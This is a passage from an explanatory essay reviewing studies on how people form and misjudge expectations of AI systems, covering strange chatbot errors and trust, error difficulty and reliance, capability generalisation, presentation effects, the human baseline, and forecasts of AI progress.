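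"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. Even after defining a concept correctly, they failed 40% of the time when asked to write or edit an example. They also got about 28% of yes-or-no questions about examples wrong, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme clearly, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones.

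The assumption of a single ability may be less wrong for machines than the assumption about difficulty, since most of the benchmarks Karten and colleagues compared ranked models similarly. Similar rankings help someone choose between models, but not predict which tasks the chosen model will fail. People also seem slow to give up the assumption of a single ability. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

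### Trust after a strange mistake

Dreyfuss and Raux measured trust in a separate experiment with Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website. Dewey matches each question to an answer that the website's staff have already checked, so it gives sound advice but sometimes answers the wrong question. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, Dewey might explain where to install the seat or discuss brands of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person is more likely to misunderstand the question in the first way.

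In the experiment, 905 current or expecting parents each read five real exchanges with the chatbot Dewey, in which the first three answers were useful and the last two were not. Half the parents saw mistakes that other parents had rated as fairly understandable, and half saw stranger mistakes that were equally useless. The drop in trust was 75% larger after the strange mistakes, and the drop in expected accuracy was 80% larger. When offered a link to either the chatbot or a collection of articles, 39% of those who had seen strange mistakes chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Within three weeks, only 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second had used it. That is about six people and 15 people, so this last difference is fragile.

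Dreyfuss and Raux consider the stronger reaction misguided, because Dewey is usually right and a strange mistake is no worse a sign than an understandable one. That may be true of Dewey, but the parents had little way of knowing it. Someone choosing among unfamiliar chatbots could reasonably treat a strange answer as a warning if poor chatbots give more strange answers than good ones do. An experiment with one chatbot can't show whether that is the case.

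A later experiment directly compared errors on easy and hard tasks and found a much weaker effect. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written instructions. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success.

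Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. People who had seen errors on easy diagrams bid only about a cent less than those who had seen errors on hard ones. That difference could easily be chance, but given the margin of error, the true gap could also be two or three cents, which is as large as the effect of two more errors. Errors on easy diagrams reduced people's general expectations of AI slightly more than errors on hard ones did. They may also have mattered more to people who rarely follow AI content, although Anthis and colleagues found this only in an exploratory analysis.

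The two sets of results are compatible. Someone who sees a single result has to guess the rest from experience with people. Participants in the diagram experiment saw ten results, roughly in order of complexity, and could notice that the failures were all at one end of that order. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept a machine with unusual weaknesses if the pattern is clear, as they do with calculators.

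The bids also changed little with the number of errors. If the tool did as well on new diagrams as in the demonstration, a chance to use it was worth 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five. Its value fell by 20 cents, but the average bid fell by only six. But participants had to write their own instructions for the new diagrams, so some may have bid low because they doubted their ability to write them.

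### How a better model can do worse

A success can mislead people into using a machine where it fails. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people generalise from one answer to another. They asked online participants how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how it had answered a different question and let them change their estimate.

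The questions came from 79 benchmark tasks, on subjects from law to arithmetic. For most random pairs, seeing one answer didn't change people's expectations about the other question. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that probably would, and used more of those. They collected 18,972 examples in all. Given one pair that had changed people's expectations and one that hadn't, BERT correctly identified which was which about 81% of the time. It also predicted that people would change their expectations more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

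Vafa and colleagues use an example from mathematics to explain how a more capable model can be less useful. Model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not simpler single-variable calculus. A user who tries both models correctly concludes that A is good only for arithmetic, but wrongly assumes that B can do all three. Suppose there are 100 questions of each kind, and a right answer earns one point while a wrong one loses c points. The user gives A only the arithmetic questions and scores 100 points, but gives B all 300 questions and scores 200 − 100c. If c is greater than 1, the user does worse with B, even though B can answer every question that A can.

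To look for this effect in real models, Vafa and colleagues scored each answer as

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong, b is the user's confidence that it would be right, and α is how much more a mistake matters than a right answer. They averaged the scores and rescaled them to between 0 and 1. With α at 1, GPT-4 did best of eight models, with 0.569, and the much smaller Alpaca did worst, with 0.466. With α at 99, which corresponds to a user who relies on a model only when at least 99% confident, GPT-4 did worst, with 0.379, and Alpaca did best, with 0.392.

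That reversal suggests that people are no better at spotting where a stronger model will fail, but not that GPT-4 would do more harm than Alpaca. With α at 99, the score depends almost entirely on how much users doubt the answers that turn out to be wrong. Their average confidence in those answers was a little over 60% for both models, and only a point or two higher for GPT-4. After the rescaling, making fewer mistakes barely raises GPT-4's score. And the confidence figures are BERT's predictions, not the judgements of people who had used GPT-4.

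Dreyfuss and Raux had 117 people assign 60 maths problems to either a person or an AI and see whether each choice succeeded. The AI solved 66% of both the grade-school and the high-school problems, while people solved 78% of the grade-school problems and 23% of the high-school ones, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the high-school problems. When the AI had a name, Morgan, and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for both kinds. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", 15% did, and the share who chose the best policy rose from 55% to 73%. In an earlier sample of 309 people, the share who used the AI for everything was also lower in the black-box version, but the share who chose the best policy was no higher. Dreyfuss and Raux think many people in that sample had misjudged which problems people find hard.

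### What people hear beforehand

In that experiment, changing only the presentation changed people's decisions. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) tested messages based on those in the media and found that presentation also affects what kind of mind people think a model has. Its questions covered 40 mental capacities rather than the pace of AI progress, so it is only indirect evidence about headlines that announce a breakthrough.

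Early expectations may also persist after people have used a system. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) concludes that people's ratings of language models reflect their expectations more than the models' performance. In one task, participants tried to recreate a picture using a chatbot, and rated their chances beforehand and their success afterwards. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people overestimate the benefits of AI on simple tasks. One task in its experiments was to name another word for "enjoy". On tasks like this, the AI may well be right and still save no time, so people can overestimate its usefulness without overestimating its ability.

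Most people learn about benchmark scores through news coverage. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, argue that scores become public claims far removed from the conditions that produced them, and mention a Forbes article about GPT-4's bar exam result. Researchers can also infer too much from a model's success. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns those who use language models in place of human participants that a model may resemble people on one task but not on related ones.

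### The idealised human

People can also misjudge a machine because they have the wrong idea of what other people can do. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this "anthropofabulation", which means tying the test for an ability to an exaggerated picture of typical human performance. A critic who concludes from a machine's mistake that it lacks an ability assumes that people, who have the ability, wouldn't make the same mistake. If people do make it under similar conditions, either they lack the ability too or the mistake doesn't show that the machine lacks it.

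The untested comparison of Claude with a six-year-old has this problem, and so does the claim that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3.

The best answer to Buckner is that people fail often, but in familiar ways. A manager knows roughly which mistakes a tired accountant will make and can check for them. A machine that makes as many mistakes, but in places where nobody would look, is harder to use safely. This objection doesn't assume that human accountants are perfect. Mancoridis and colleagues make this kind of argument when they say that no human would give GPT-4o's combination of answers about rhyme.

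However, the answer depends on evidence about how people fail. Mancoridis and colleagues treat as true by definition that anyone who understands a concept well enough to define it can also use it. But many students can define the sunk cost fallacy and still miss an example of it in a story. If people who gave correct definitions also misjudged a quarter of the examples, the models' errors would look much less strange. Buckner's demand for a measured human baseline therefore applies to claims about the pattern of errors as well as their number.

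For some uses, it doesn't matter whether a machine performs as well as humans. A hospital that needs a drug calculator to be right 99.9% of the time should reject one that is right 95% of the time, even if doctors do no better without a calculator.

### Two forecasts that missed in opposite directions

Forecasts show what people expected before they knew the result. On Metaculus, a website where the public makes predictions, forecasters in 2025 expected Claude to finish *Pokémon Red* sooner than it did. One participant blamed part of the error on their own regular updates about Claude's progress. The forecasts were much better in 2026. From February they were mostly for May or June, and Claude finished in May.

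The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and experienced forecasters, found an apparent error in the other direction. Its median expert forecast a score of 14% on a hard coding benchmark for 2026, and a model has since scored 33% on an earlier set of problems. If those problems were easier, or the model had seen similar ones in training, its score on the set the experts were asked about could be closer to 14%.

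The Pokémon case shows that people who follow a model closely can expect too much of it, and the coding case suggests that experts can expect too little. The two cases involve different people, tasks and kinds of question, so it is hard to say why the errors differ. One possible reason is that viewers had watched Claude pass one obstacle after another, which may have made the finish look close, whereas a low benchmark score gives little sense of progress. The Pokémon date also depended on when Anthropic released new models and how the harness changed, so forecasters could have judged Claude's ability well and still got the date wrong.

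Two misses cannot establish a general bias. A good median forecast should turn out too high about half the time and too low the other half, so an unbiased forecaster who made two independent forecasts would miss once in each direction 50% of the time. A forecaster who underestimated progress in 80% of cases would still miss once in each direction 32% of the time.

If 15 or more of 20 independent forecasts missed in the same direction, that would be good evidence of bias, because an unbiased forecaster would get such a result only about 4% of the time. Twenty forecasts about the same year's models would be weaker evidence, because one unexpectedly good model could make all of them too low.
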